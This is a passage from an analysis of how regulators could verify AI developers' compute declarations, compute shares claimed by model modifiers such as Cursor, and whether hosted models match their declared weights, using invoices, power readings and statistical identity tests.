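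A regulator could also use the same two numbers to check whether the model is over the threshold. If the provider's report is accurate to within its margin, the true figure is at least 0.7 × 1.8 × 10^25, or 1.26 × 10^25, which is above the threshold whatever the developer declared. The same would be true of any provider report above about 1.43 × 10^25, as long as it covered only the training run and not the developer's other uses of the chips. So a regulator should check separately whether the two reports are compatible and whether either one alone puts the model over the threshold.

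A smaller margin for the provider would also help. If its report were accurate to within 5%, the largest ratio between honest reports would drop to 1.05/0.7, or 1.5, which applies when the developer's figure is higher. When the developer's figure is lower, as it would be if the developer were hiding compute, the limit would be 1.3/0.95, or about 1.37. But no provider can be that accurate about FLOP if it has to guess the utilisation.

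Comparing chip-hours directly avoids this problem because both companies count the hours instead of estimating them. A tolerance of a few percent would probably cover differences in when each company starts and stops counting. The regulator could then use the confirmed chip-hours to test the rest of the developer's declaration.

The results for the 23 models also suggest that 1.86 is too strict for comparing the two formulas. The ratio between them averages 1.4 with a standard deviation of 0.68, so some of those models almost certainly exceed 1.86, though nobody has accused their developers of lying. *Training Compute Thresholds* cites earlier work that found differences of up to a factor of two, and suggests treating a difference of more than a factor of ten as evidence of a breach. That would be too loose for routine checks, since a developer could declare a ninth of its compute and stay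 within the limit. It makes more sense for a regulator to presume a breach above a factor of ten but start asking questions at a much smaller gap.

### The dispute over what counts

Even with accurate records, it can be unclear which work belongs in the total. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* gives DeepSeek-V3 as an example. DeepSeek reported that the model cost less than $6 million to train, but that figure left out the cost of training DeepSeek-R1, another of its models, whose outputs the developers had used to improve V3. The paper calls this kind of accounting "myopic" and recommends that developers count all the computing that goes into a project.

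The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group set up by large AI companies, prefers a narrower count. According to *Practical Principles*, the Forum would include only the training of the final model from start to finish. It would exclude abandoned versions and calculations that chips repeat to save memory. *Practical Principles* objects that developers could then move much of a project's computing into the exempt categories.

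The Commission's rule is somewhere in between. Developers should generally count all the compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, with listed exceptions that include repeated calculations. The three approaches in the table differ on several large items. "Synthetic data" is training data that an AI model generated.

| Work | European Commission | *Training Compute Thresholds* | *Practical Principles* |
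|---|---|---|---|
| Failed experiments and abandoned versions | Exclude if only the staff learned from them | Exclude | Count |
| Training a "teacher" model whose outputs help train the final one | Exclude | Exclude | Count |
| Generating private synthetic data | Count, including discarded examples | Exclude if other models could reuse the data | Count |
| Work done only to reduce risks to society | Exclude tests, count further training | Count further training | Exclude, with a justification |

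The Commission's rule would allow DeepSeek to leave out the training of R1, as it did. But a developer that generates 100 private examples and trains on the best ten must count the compute used to generate all 100.

A broad count of compute is harder to manipulate, and it includes work that may well have improved the model. But a company's basic research can contribute to several models, and it isn't obvious how to divide that compute among them. A narrow count stays closer to the model the law is meant to classify.

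The two papers also disagree about safety work. *Practical Principles* would exempt it so that developers have no reason to do less of it, while *Training Compute Thresholds* warns that training a model to be safer can also make it more capable. An exemption for safety tests seems easier to defend than one for further training, because a test doesn't change the model.

The broad count is easier to compare with a provider's records because the invoice covers the abandoned runs as well as the successful one. Each exclusion creates a gap between the two reports, even when both are honest. *Training Compute Thresholds* would widen the gap by letting developers skip detailed tracking of minor operations that together use less than 20% of the total. If a developer left out a full 20%, the provider's total would be 25% higher than the declared one, even if neither company had made an error.

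The law could keep a narrow definition for its threshold and still require the developer to account for all its chip time. *Practical Principles* recommends an itemised report that an auditor can check, with a justification for each estimate and exemption. In the worked example, the report might list 4.4 million hours for the final run, 1.6 million for an abandoned one, and 1 million for experiments and tests. Only the final run might count towards the threshold, but the three items should add up to the 7 million hours on the invoice. The provider can therefore confirm that the developer hasn't left any hours out, though it usually can't confirm what each job was for.

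Some of the relevant computation never appears on the compute provider's invoice. For example, a developer may pay another AI company to generate synthetic data with that company's model. The Commission would count the computation used to generate this data if the data stays private, but the developer doesn't know how much each answer took, and its own compute provider has no record of the purchase. *Practical Principles* would allow a reasonable estimate based on the price. It also recommends a separate legal threshold for development costs, partly because an auditor can check what the developer paid even when nobody will disclose the compute.

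### When a developer uses several providers

A large developer may rent chips from several cloud companies, often because no single company has enough available. If three providers each supply 6 × 10^24 FLOP for the same model, its training compute is 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, but each provider's records show a customer well below the 10^25 threshold. All three records are accurate, but somebody has to add them together to see that the model is over the threshold.

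Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe how this might work under a possible future US export control that limits how much computing foreign cloud companies may sell to certain customers. Each provider would collect its bills and its logs of which customer had which chips, then calculate each customer's FLOP with the same hardware-based formula that the Commission uses. Where the provider couldn't measure utilisation, it would use a standard assumption or work from power consumption. It would then check each customer's total against the hours it had billed, and report to the government or an accredited auditor twice a year.

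Avellar and Grunewald think this would probably need a platform for cloud companies to share information, similar to the arrangements banks use to detect fraud across institutions. They rate the audits as moderately effective, based on their own judgement rather than a test. The reports would also arrive too late to stop many training runs, since a large run usually takes two to four months.

Adding up the records requires providers to recognise the same customer, even if it rents through different subsidiaries, and to report the same quantities for the same period. Chip-hours for each type of chip would be the safest measure, because FLOP totals aren't comparable if providers assume different utilisation rates. If one cloud company rents chips from another and then rents them out again, both will record the same hours, so whoever adds up the records must avoid counting those hours twice.

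Cloud companies may object to showing their customers' usage to competitors. They could instead send the usage data to the regulator, which would check it against developers' figures and keep the individual records confidential.

About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, according to *Training Compute Thresholds*, so an EU regulator would also need help from other governments or the power to demand records abroad. As an alternative, *Training Compute Thresholds* suggests encouraging developers to ask their cloud companies for usage data and submit it voluntarily. This data could support a developer's declaration, but it couldn't show that the declaration was complete, because the developer would decide which providers to ask. The comparison is also much less useful when the developer owns the data centre.

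### What power readings could add

Electricity use offers another way to check chip-hours. EU developers must already document the energy used in training, and *Training Compute Thresholds* suggests estimating chip-hours from that figure. An H100 has a maximum rated power of about 700 watts, so at full power the chips alone would use about 4.9 gigawatt-hours over 7 million chip-hours, and about 3.1 gigawatt-hours over the 4.4 million chip-hours of the final run. Cooling and other equipment add to both figures. An electricity bill or a reading from a meter outside the developer's control would be better evidence than the developer's own figure.

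A power meter might also show whether the chips were training a model or running a finished one. During training, thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then exchange their results, so the data centre's power draw rises and falls about once a second. The power draw is much less regular when a finished model is answering users' questions.

In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) developed a way to find this rhythm in a whole facility's power readings, even when the rhythm's speed drifts. They tested it on simulated data centres whose operators said they were only answering users' questions. The method detected at least 96% of the training runs that operators had not tried to disguise, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter had to take at least two readings per second.

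This could help with the 2.6 million unexplained hours in the worked example. If the developer said it had used them to serve customers, but the meter showed a pattern typical of training on those dates, the regulator would have good reason to doubt the explanation.

The evidence comes entirely from simulations, and Kimpson and colleagues point out that other work with a similar rhythm can also set off the detector. Each test covered five minutes of readings. A day contains 288 such periods, so a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about three false alarms a day at a data centre where no training was happening. A regulator would need to see a pattern over many hours before acting. The method also detects only whether training is happening, not how much computation it used or which customer's model was being trained, so the regulator would still need the provider's chip-hours.

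## How much of a model's training was done by the company that sells it?

A downstream modifier works out its share of a model's training from its own compute, which it can measure, and the original developer's compute, which it usually has to get from somebody else. A March 2026 dispute over the coding model Composer 2 is a good test of how much outsiders can learn from a claimed share. The EU uses almost the same fraction to decide when a modifier takes on a developer's legal duties.

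### Cursor and Kimi

Cursor, which sells an AI code editor, launched Composer 2 as its own coding model without naming a base model. A user on X then posted a screenshot of an identifier from Cursor's systems that began with "kimi-k2p5". The Chinese developer Moonshot AI publishes the weights of its Kimi K2.5 model for anyone to download.

Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice-president of product, confirmed that Composer 2 started from an open-source model. He wrote that "only ~1/4 of the compute" behind the finished model came from the base, according to techbird365's blog post *Cursor Admits New AI Coding Model Is Built on Moonshot's Kimi* (2026). The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reported the quarter as a share of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. The two claims differ because Cursor also used a lot of reinforcement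 learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training rewards the successful attempts. The direct quotation is probably the better guide to what Robinson meant.

Moonshot didn't object. Its Kimi account congratulated Cursor in a post that Willison (2026) reproduced on 20 March, and described an "authorized commercial partnership" in which Cursor used K2.5 through Fireworks AI, which hosts models. Aman Sanger, a co-founder of Cursor, admitted that the launch post should have mentioned Kimi. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) does name it. According to BestHub's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5*, Robinson also promised to be clear about the base model next time. Cursor named Kimi K2.5 when it launched Composer 2.5 in May.

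Cursor and Moonshot therefore agree on which model Composer 2 came from, and Fireworks AI could confirm it from its own records, but the one-quarter figure is harder to check.

### What the quarter implies

Robinson gave a share of the model's training compute but not the total. We can estimate the base model's compute from Moonshot's published figures, then use the share to estimate the total.

K2.5 was developed from an earlier model, Kimi K2, which uses about 32 billion parameters for each token. Digital Applied (2026) gives 15.5 trillion training tokens for K2, while Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), gives 15 trillion. The higher figure gives an architecture-based estimate of 6 × (32 × 10^9) × (15.5 × 10^12), or about 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP. If that was a quarter of the total, training Composer 2 took about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

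But this leaves out the training that turned K2 into K2.5. Moonshot took a nearly finished version of K2 and trained it on another 15 trillion tokens of text and images, then on 700 billion tokens that included long documents and videos. Kimi's announcement also describes the 15 trillion tokens as further training on top of K2. Together, the two stages add about 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP, which doubles the compute that went into the base.

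Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* attributes 85% of the model's compute to Cursor's additional training, which leaves 15% for the base model.

| Claim | Training counted as the base | Base compute | Implied total | Cursor's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2, base is 25% | K2 only | 3.0 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^25 | 8.9 × 10^24 |
| Composer 2, base is 25% | K2 and K2.5 | 6.0 × 10^24 | 2.4 × 10^25 | 1.8 × 10^25 |
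| Composer 2.5, base is 15% | K2 and K2.5 | 6.0 × 10^24 | 4.0 × 10^25 | 3.4 × 10^25 |

These figures are calculated from public statements rather than measured. They leave out Moonshot's own reinforcement learning, so the base is probably somewhat too low. The quarter is also a round number, and if the true share were 30%, the total in the second row would be 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP, while at 20% it would be 3.0 × 10^25.

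Cursor's 85% figure also doesn't show whether the other 15% includes both of Moonshot's training stages or only one. If Cursor counted only K2, the total for Composer 2.5 would be about 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP, half the figure in the table.

According to an outside estimate by elie (2026), in *cursor is at frontier scale, both in terms of performance and compute*, the budget for Composer 2.5 could have pretrained a model with 200 billion active parameters on about 56 trillion tokens. That is about 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP, or 1.7 times the total in the table. Honest estimates by different methods can differ by that much, so the gap isn't evidence against Cursor's 85% figure.

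Robinson cited the share to explain why Composer 2's test scores were so different from Kimi's. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* gives scores of 61.3 for Composer 2 and 36.0 for K2.5 on Cursor's in-house coding test. The gap is consistent with a lot of further training on the work Cursor's customers do, but a regulator can't determine from test scores whether Cursor's share was 50% or 75%.

### Other meanings of "compute"

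Cursor's own statements leave some room for interpretation. Synopticon Research quotes Sanger describing Cursor's training as "a 4× scale-up". The base model's share was 25%, as Robinson claimed, if the total was four times the base, or 20% if Cursor's part alone was four times the base.

Compute could also be measured in money. Synopticon Research puts the cost of K2.5 at about $8.8 million and Cursor's additional spending at $26 million or $35 million, depending on how one reads Sanger's remark. But the two figures for Cursor are roughly three and four times $8.8 million, so they only restate the claimed share in dollars. The share based on actual spending could be quite different, since the companies may have paid different prices for the same amount of computation.

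Chip-hours would be misleading here, although they are usually the best quantity for checking one company's records against another's. Lockwood's page of notes, *Kimi K2.5*, quotes Moonshot as saying it trained that model on Nvidia H800 chips. Cursor used the much newer B300. If a B300 did four times as much work per hour as an H800, and Cursor did 75% of the computation, Cursor would have used only 43% of the chip-hours.

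Reinforcement learning also makes the share harder to measure, because the model has to generate attempts before it can learn from them, and a count of training compute may leave that generation out. Generating a token takes about a third as much computation as training on it. If Cursor's 75% was all reinforcement learning and Cursor trained on every token it generated, a quarter of that 75% went to generation. Leaving it out would cut Cursor's share from 75% to about 69%. If Cursor discarded some attempts without training on them, the drop would be larger.

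Fireworks AI should also have records of this part, because it ran the generation for Composer 2 and Cursor sent it updated weights after every training step. Those records should show roughly how many tokens it generated and how many updates it received, and a regulator could compare both numbers with Cursor's account. But they wouldn't cover the earlier stage, in which Cursor continued Kimi's pretraining on code. The regulator would need the records of whoever owned the B300s to check that stage.

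### The EU's one-third rule

The European Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a downstream modifier as the provider of the modified model, with a developer's duties, if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original model's training. The threshold is relative because training a larger model on the same data takes more compute. The Commission calls the rule an "indicative criterion" and, when it wrote the guidelines, expected few modifications to meet it.

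A claimed share is enough to apply this rule, even if nobody knows the totals. Let B be the original compute and M the modifier's. The modifier crosses the line when M > B/3, which is the same as

M / (M + B) > 1/4.

A company that did more than a quarter of the combined training therefore meets the criterion. Cursor claims shares of 75% and 85%, which correspond to three times and about 5.7 times the original compute.

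A regulator can easily check the share of training a company reports by comparing what the company tells customers with what it tells the Commission. A company has a reason to advertise a large share if it wants credit for its model, and a reason to report a small one if it wants to avoid a provider's duties. Because both statements come from the same company, a match is only weak evidence that the share is accurate, but the company would have trouble explaining a mismatch.

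Most modifiers that cross the threshold have fairly light duties. They must document their modification, have a copyright policy for the data they added, and publish a summary of that data. If the original model poses systemic risk, the modified one does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the heavier safety duties.

### When the original figure is missing

Many modifiers won't know the original model's training compute (B), because the documentation that developers must give downstream companies doesn't include it. Under the guidelines, a modifier should then estimate B. If it can't, it uses a threshold of one third of 10^25 FLOP when the original model has systemic risk, and one third of 10^23 FLOP for any other general-purpose model.

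The fallback is nearly always stricter than the real threshold, because 10^25 and 10^23 FLOP are roughly the smallest amounts of compute in each class. K2.5's training compute is 6.0 × 10^24 FLOP, so the real threshold is a third of that, or 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP. A modifier that couldn't estimate K2.5's compute would have to use 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which is about 60 times lower. Modifiers therefore have good reason to ask the developer for the training compute or work it out from published details.

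The two companies may also want different answers. A developer just above 10^25 FLOP would benefit from a lower figure for the original model, while a modifier trying to stay below one-third would benefit from a higher one. If both report a figure for B that they worked out separately, agreement is stronger evidence than usual, because the same false figure is unlikely to benefit both.

Some developers let customers fine-tune a model on the developer's servers, without holding the weights themselves. The guidelines suggest that control of the weights may help decide whether the developer or the customer counts as the modifier. When the fine-tuning runs on its own servers, the developer should at least have its own record of how much the customer did.

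### Adding up inherited compute

Under paragraph 121 of the guidelines, a developer that starts from existing weights should include the compute used to produce them when it estimates its model's cumulative compute. Otherwise, two companies could each use 6 × 10^24 FLOP on the same model, one after the other, and neither would report more than 10^25.

In the first row of the table, Cursor's part is 8.9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold for systemic risk, but the total with the inherited compute is above it. In the other two rows, Cursor's part alone is above the threshold.

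None of this shows that Cursor broke a rule. The totals depend on rounded shares, and the guidelines aren't binding. Composer is also a specialised coding model, and the guidelines exclude models that can competently do only a narrow set of tasks, however much compute their training used. A developer whose model crosses the threshold can still argue that it doesn't pose systemic risk.

The answer also depends on how compute is defined. For a model without systemic risk, the Commission counts only compute that contributes directly to changing the model's parameters. It isn't obvious whether that includes the compute used to generate attempts for reinforcement learning. The broader count for the systemic-risk threshold probably includes it.

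Cursor is training its next model from scratch with SpaceXAI, so the question of who did what share of the training should no longer arise. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reported that Cursor would train on SpaceX's hardware and that SpaceX had obtained the right to buy the company. SpaceX has since bought it, which creates a different problem because the developer and its compute provider now have the same owner.

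### Distillation

A company can also build on another's work without copying any weights. In distillation, it trains its own model on the answers of a "teacher" model. The Commission doesn't count the teacher's training toward the new model's compute, even though the new model can gain much of the teacher's ability.

Generating the answers takes very little compute by comparison. If a company bought 10 billion tokens from a teacher with 100 billion active parameters, generating them would take about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, or a five-thousandth of the EU's threshold. An amount that small would barely show up even in perfect compute records from everyone involved.

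The useful evidence is in the access logs of the company that hosts the teacher model. These can show which accounts sent requests, when, how many tokens they received and, if the host keeps the text, the contents of the requests. A regulator could compare the logs with what the downstream company reported about where its training data came from. If the company declared that it had used no outside model, but had collected billions of tokens of worked solutions through its accounts just before training began, the regulator would have reason to ask for an explanation.

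Logs don't record what customers do with the answers, though, and honest customers can look suspicious. The Decoder points out that Cursor competes with Anthropic and OpenAI while depending on their models. Anthropic's and OpenAI's logs should therefore contain an enormous number of coding requests from Cursor, because its customers use those models in its editor. Cursor also runs rival models on its own coding test to compare them with Composer. The volume of requests alone would be poor evidence that such a company was distilling their models.

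Logs can also miss distillation. A company could buy answers through a reseller or use accounts in other names, and the host would then have to use payment details or network addresses to link those accounts to the company.

When the teacher model belongs to the same company, there may be no logs outside that company. For example, Moonshot trained K2.5 partly on answers from K2, K2 Thinking and other in-house models. The K2.5 technical report describes this, but only Moonshot would have the records to confirm that the list of teachers is complete.

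A regulator with access to both companies' files could run a stronger test by searching the downstream company's training data for long passages from the host's logs. A few matches would be weak evidence, since people post AI-written text on the web and developers collect it. Thousands of matches with answers that the host sent only to that company's accounts would be much harder to explain this way. The test requires the host to have kept the text. The regulator should search the logs itself, because the host may be a competitor with an interest in the result.

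## Is a hosted model the one its developer described?

Anyone with a copy of a model's published weights can check, often for less than a dollar, whether a host's answers look like that model's. If they don't, the host may have swapped in a cheaper model, but it may also have used the wrong settings or run into a bug in the developer's files. A closed model is much harder to check because its customers have no copy to compare it with.

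### Why hosts differ

OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many hosts, finds that hosts running the same weights get different results, though in principle the results should match. *Provider Variance* (Clark, 2025) attributes the differences to the complexity of running models for large numbers of customers. Epoch AI gave a science test to one open-weight model, GLM-4.6, through 15 hosts. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, the choice of host caused the largest differences in Epoch's scores.

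Some hosts save memory by storing each parameter in fewer bits, which is called quantisation. A model with 70 billion parameters needs about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter but 35 at 4 bits, so it fits on fewer chips. Rounding the parameters this way changes some of the model's answers.

Hosts also choose the decoding settings, such as temperature, which control how the model picks each word. At a low temperature, it nearly always picks the most likely one. A host may cut off long answers, which lowers a maths score if the model hasn't finished working. It may also get the chat template wrong, which is the code that arranges a conversation into the format the model saw in training. Or the host may serve a different model and charge for the advertised one.

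Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, ran OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b on a 2025 maths exam through several hosts. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, recorded the median scores from 32 runs on two dates:

| Host | 15 August 2025 | 20 August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebras, Nebius, Fireworks, Deepinfra, Novita, Together AI | 93.3% | 93.3% |
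| Parasail | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Groq | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Amazon | 83.3% | 80.0% |
| Azure | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Google Vertex | Not listed | 83.3% |
| CompactifAI | 36.7% | Not listed |

CompactifAI openly sells compressed models, which probably explains its score. Azure scored poorly because it was running an old version of vLLM, an open-source program that many hosts use to run models. That version ignored requests for "high" reasoning effort and used medium for everyone. Microsoft updated the software, and within days Azure had caught up with the best hosts. A regulator that fined Azure on 15 August for serving a worse model would have mistaken the effect of outdated software for a difference in the model.

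### Moonshot's Vendor Verifier

Moonshot built a tool for checking other companies that host its Kimi models. The first version looks at tool calls, the structured requests a model writes when it wants other software to do something, such as search the web. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* describes an adaptation of the tool, which works like this:

1. The tester sends the host a fixed set of conversations, each with a list of tools the model may use.
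2. For each conversation, the tester records whether the model called a tool or just replied in text.
3. If the model called a tool, the tester checks that the call follows the tool's declared format.
4. The tester compares the host's decisions with those of Moonshot's own service on the same conversations.

The last comparison gives an F1 score:

F1 = 2a / (2a + b + c)

Here a is the number of conversations in which both services called a tool, b is the number in which only the host did, and c is the number in which only Moonshot did. The rough pass mark is 0.73. If each service called a tool in 1,000 conversations, and 730 of those were the same conversations, the host would just pass, even though Moonshot's service called no tool in 27% of the conversations where the host did. The test has to allow some difference because the model picks its words partly at random, but this pass mark allows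 a lot.

An earlier scoring method gave each host a percentage for its similarity to Moonshot's service over 4,000 requests. SourcePulse's *K2-Vendor-Verifier by MoonshotAI* lists these results for the K2-0905 model:

| Host | Similarity to Moonshot's service |
|---|---|
| Moonshot's own Turbo service | 99.26% |
| NovitaAI | 92.87% |
| Groq | 89.39% |
| Fireworks | 88.83% |
| Nebius | 70.49% |
| Chutes | 49.12% |
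| AtlasCloud | 48.93% |

SourcePulse is a secondary source and gives no test date, so the table is a poor guide to how these hosts perform now. The percentage also compares only totals, such as the number of successful calls and format errors. Two services could have identical totals but call tools in different conversations, a difference that the F1 score captures.

Moonshot also competes with the hosts it ranks. Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* tells customers to choose a host by performance as well as price and speed, and promotes the company's own service as better at tool calls. Because Moonshot published the test conversations, a host that disputes its result can rerun the test. But a host could also learn to recognise those conversations and save its best service for them.

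Moonshot expanded the verifier to six tests when it released Kimi K2.6. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* traces a large share of the earlier complaints to wrong decoding settings, so the first test checks whether the host enforces the right ones. The others cover text in images, questions about images, a maths exam, tool calls and coding, though the coding test isn't public. Moonshot gives its own score for three of them, along with the settings it used. Its score on the maths exam is 98.4%, averaged over 32 runs. It allowed up to 98,304 tokens per answer, so the test should expose hosts that cut answers short.

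The full set took about 15 hours on two servers with eight chips each, or 240 chip-hours. Moonshot promised a public leaderboard and gives hosts early access to new models so they can find faults before customers do.

### When the host isn't at fault

An engineer ran the original 4,000 requests on vLLM and got what looked like a disastrous result. Moonshot's service had made 1,286 valid tool calls, and vLLM managed 218. Any host using that version of vLLM with Moonshot's published files would probably have looked just as bad. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* traces the gap to three faults:

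- The chat template should have ended each prompt with a marker telling the model that it was its turn to reply. Moonshot's files didn't declare this option in the way vLLM required for security reasons, so vLLM left the marker out.
- vLLM converted empty messages into a short piece of code, and Moonshot's template pasted the code into the conversation.
- vLLM threw away some usable tool calls because their labels didn't exactly match Moonshot's format. Moonshot's own service avoids this by correcting the labels in earlier messages before the model sees them.

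Moonshot fixed the first two faults in its own files. After that, the model made about 1,000 valid tool calls on vLLM (vLLM's account gives both 971 and 1,007). More than 300 other calls still failed the format check, some because the model called tools that weren't in the request. Moonshot's service prevents this with an extra program, the "Enforcer", and vLLM had no equivalent.

So a host could run exactly the published weights and still fall short of the developer's service, because the developer had tested the weights together with software that hosts didn't have. Before blaming the host for a mismatch, a regulator should ask whether the developer's reference result came from the model alone or from the whole service.

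### How big a gap is too big?

Suppose a developer reports that its model solves 80% of a set of tasks, but a host's version solves only 74%. The null hypothesis is that the host serves the declared model, so its true success rate is also 80%. Even then, its score on n tasks will vary by chance, with a standard error of

√(0.8 × 0.2 / n).

With 200 tasks, the standard error is 2.8 percentage points and the gap is about 2.1 standard errors. An honest host's score would differ from 80% by at least this much, in either direction, about 3% of the time. With 500 tasks, the same gap is about 3.4 standard errors, and an honest host would almost never produce it.

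This calculation treats the developer's 80% as exact. If the developer also tested the model on only 200 tasks, and they were different ones, its score is uncertain too and the gap drops to about 1.4 standard errors. With 500 tasks each, the gap is about 2.3 standard errors.

The comparison is stronger if both companies use the same tasks and publish the result for each one. Suppose that, out of 200 tasks, the hosted model fails 16 that the developer's copy solved and solves 4 that the developer's copy failed. The gap is still 6 points, but the other 180 tasks no longer add noise, so the gap is now 12/√20, or about 2.7 standard errors. A regulator could learn more from the same test by requiring task-by-task results instead of a single percentage.

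Testing many hosts also raises the chance of a false flag. A test at the 5% level wrongly flags one honest host in 20, so a regulator that tests 31 honest hosts should expect about 1.5 false flags and has an 80% chance of at least one. It could divide the 5% by 31, which raises the gap needed to flag a host from about 2 standard errors to about 3.2. In the first example, the host with the 6-point gap would then not be flagged with 200 tasks but would be with 500.

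Testing the same host repeatedly also makes a false alarm more likely. An honest host tested every month at the 5% level has a 46% chance of failing at least once in a year. OpenRouter re-rates its hosts about every five minutes (Oliva, 2026, *Auto Exacto*). That is sensible for choosing where to send the next request, because a mistake does little harm, but a regulator would need to repeat a failed test before acting on it.

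### Tests that compare the answers themselves

A score reduces each answer to right or wrong. Tests of model identity use the text of the answers, so they can detect changes that barely affect the score.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, sent each of 25 prompts to a model ten times and collected the same number of answers from a reference copy. Their null hypothesis is that both sources are equally likely to give any particular answer. The test compares pairs of answers and counts the positions where they match. The host fails the test if answers from the same source match each other at noticeably more positions than answers from different sources do.

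In summer 2024, researchers tested whether nine hosts were serving the Llama models that Meta had released. The test covered 31 endpoints (an endpoint is one model at one host) and accepted both 32-bit and 16-bit versions as honest. At the 1% significance level, chance should have produced about 0.3 false flags. The test flagged 11 endpoints, including all of Perplexity's and several of Amazon's.

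Perplexity's version of one small Llama model was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5-Turbo was. The distance measures how much the text differs, not why, so it doesn't show that Perplexity had swapped the model. A pass can also mislead, since Together AI passed every test even though it had disclosed that it used quantisation. The paper discloses that one of its authors co-founded Together AI and states that the company didn't see the results before publication.

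A host that recognised repeated prompts could send them to the declared model and so pass a test. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that makes this harder by sending each prompt to the host only once and using prompts from real conversations. The tester generates 100 answers to each prompt on a local copy of the declared model and ranks the host's answer among them by how predictable its words are. If the host serves the declared model, its answers should be spread evenly across the ranks.

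The rank test also ignores some trivial differences. One host left out the space at the start of each answer, and Gao and colleagues' test flagged it 100% of the time. When Zhu and colleagues put the space back, that test flagged the host 21% of the time. They haven't tried their rank test on a host that knows exactly how the test works.

Both tests treat almost any difference from the reference copy as a failure, although honest hosts use different settings. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian, Yuan and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a test that allows for this. The tester sends each of 200 prompts once and uses the declared model's weights to calculate how surprising each answer is. The tester then finds the temperature that best fits the whole batch, which removes most of the effect of honest settings. Finally, the tester counts the answers that are still too surprising by more than three standard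 deviations.

The limit on that count comes from running the declared model locally in 16 to 19 honest set-ups. In one version of the test, a host fails if more than 7 of its 200 answers are too surprising. If it secretly answers 10% of requests with another model, about 20 answers come from the substitute, and roughly 8 of those must be too surprising for the host to fail. At 5%, only about 10 answers come from the substitute, so most of them would have to be too surprising.

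| Test | Requests to the host | What the tester needs | Detection rate | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 250 | 250 answers from a reference copy | Median of 77.4% for models with quantisation or a hidden watermark | Set at 5% |
| Zhu and colleagues | 100 | The weights, to generate 10,000 answers | Average of 39–64% for 4-bit copies and 5–13% for 8-bit copies | 6–9% for the same model on a different chip |
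| Mei and colleagues | 200 | The weights and sample answers from honest set-ups | At least 69% in 13 of 16 cases, with 10% of answers from another model | At most 6.9% on each of 26 honest endpoints |

The detection rates aren't directly comparable, because Gao and colleagues altered the model for every answer, while Zhu and colleagues averaged over hosts that used a substitute model for anywhere from none to all of their answers. Even so, the rank test can't reliably detect 8-bit copies, since it flags some of them no more often than it would flag an honest host.

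Mei and colleagues also recalibrated adapted versions of the two older tests to accept the same honest settings. Neither then detected a 10% substitution with 200 requests. As with the margins for compute estimates, allowing for more honest variation also means missing more cheating. But a narrower rule can wrongly flag even the model developer's own service, as Mei and colleagues' test did 27% of the time when they left one common type of setting out of their honest set-ups.

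API-TAIL also misses some changes to a model. For long answers from one service running the previous release of the same model, it detected the swap at most 7% of the time, even when that release supplied a quarter of the answers. Hosts that stored the model in 4-bit numbers nearly always passed the test when answers were short. The false-alarm rates come from real hosts, but Mei and colleagues created the substitutions by mixing answers from two models and did not catch a host doing it.

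### What a result means for open and closed models

For an open-weight model, a failed test is good evidence that the host's answers differ from what the declared model would produce in any set-up the tester accepts. It isn't evidence of intent, so the next step is to ask the host for its settings and software version, then test again after any fix. A pass makes a large substitution unlikely on ordinary prompts during the test, but it can't rule out an occasional swap or a very similar model. A pass also can't confirm the developer's 80%, because a host can faithfully serve a model whose developer exaggerated its score.

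With a closed model, the deployer can't run the rank test or API-TAIL because both need the weights. It can still compare answers using Gao and colleagues' method to check whether a cloud host's service differs from the developer's own, or whether a service has changed since last month. But this wouldn't reveal that a developer had described one model to regulators and supplied another to everybody, because all the services would match.

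Some hosts return the probability the model gave each token, which helps a little in checking which model they are running. Kim and Lee, in *What Can Passive API Access Verify About Model Provenance?*, tested 182 model variants and found that one such probability per token was enough to screen for models descended from a known one, but not to identify which descendant the host was running. The method might raise suspicions about an undisclosed base model, but it wouldn't prove that a closed service matched its documentation.

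The European Commission is in a better position because it can demand access to a closed model's weights. It could buy answers through ordinary customer accounts and run API-TAIL on them using the weights it obtained. That would test whether customers are getting the same model the developer gave the Commission.

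## What follows when two parties report different capabilities?

Two parties that agree on which model they tested can still get very different scores if they elicited its capabilities differently. A regulator that sees a gap should compare the test set-ups before suspecting anyone of lying. If the set-ups don't explain the gap, the regulator should then ask whether the developer gains from a high score or a low one.

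### One model, 62.7% and 99.9%

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. In September 2026, the foundation behind it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. A harness is the software that shows the model each position and carries out its moves. With the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and summarises long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores on the same non-public games:

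| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better with the adapter and no reasoning effort than without the adapter at maximum effort. Higher spending doesn't explain the gap either, since the run that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000 and the one that scored 62.7% cost about $26,000.

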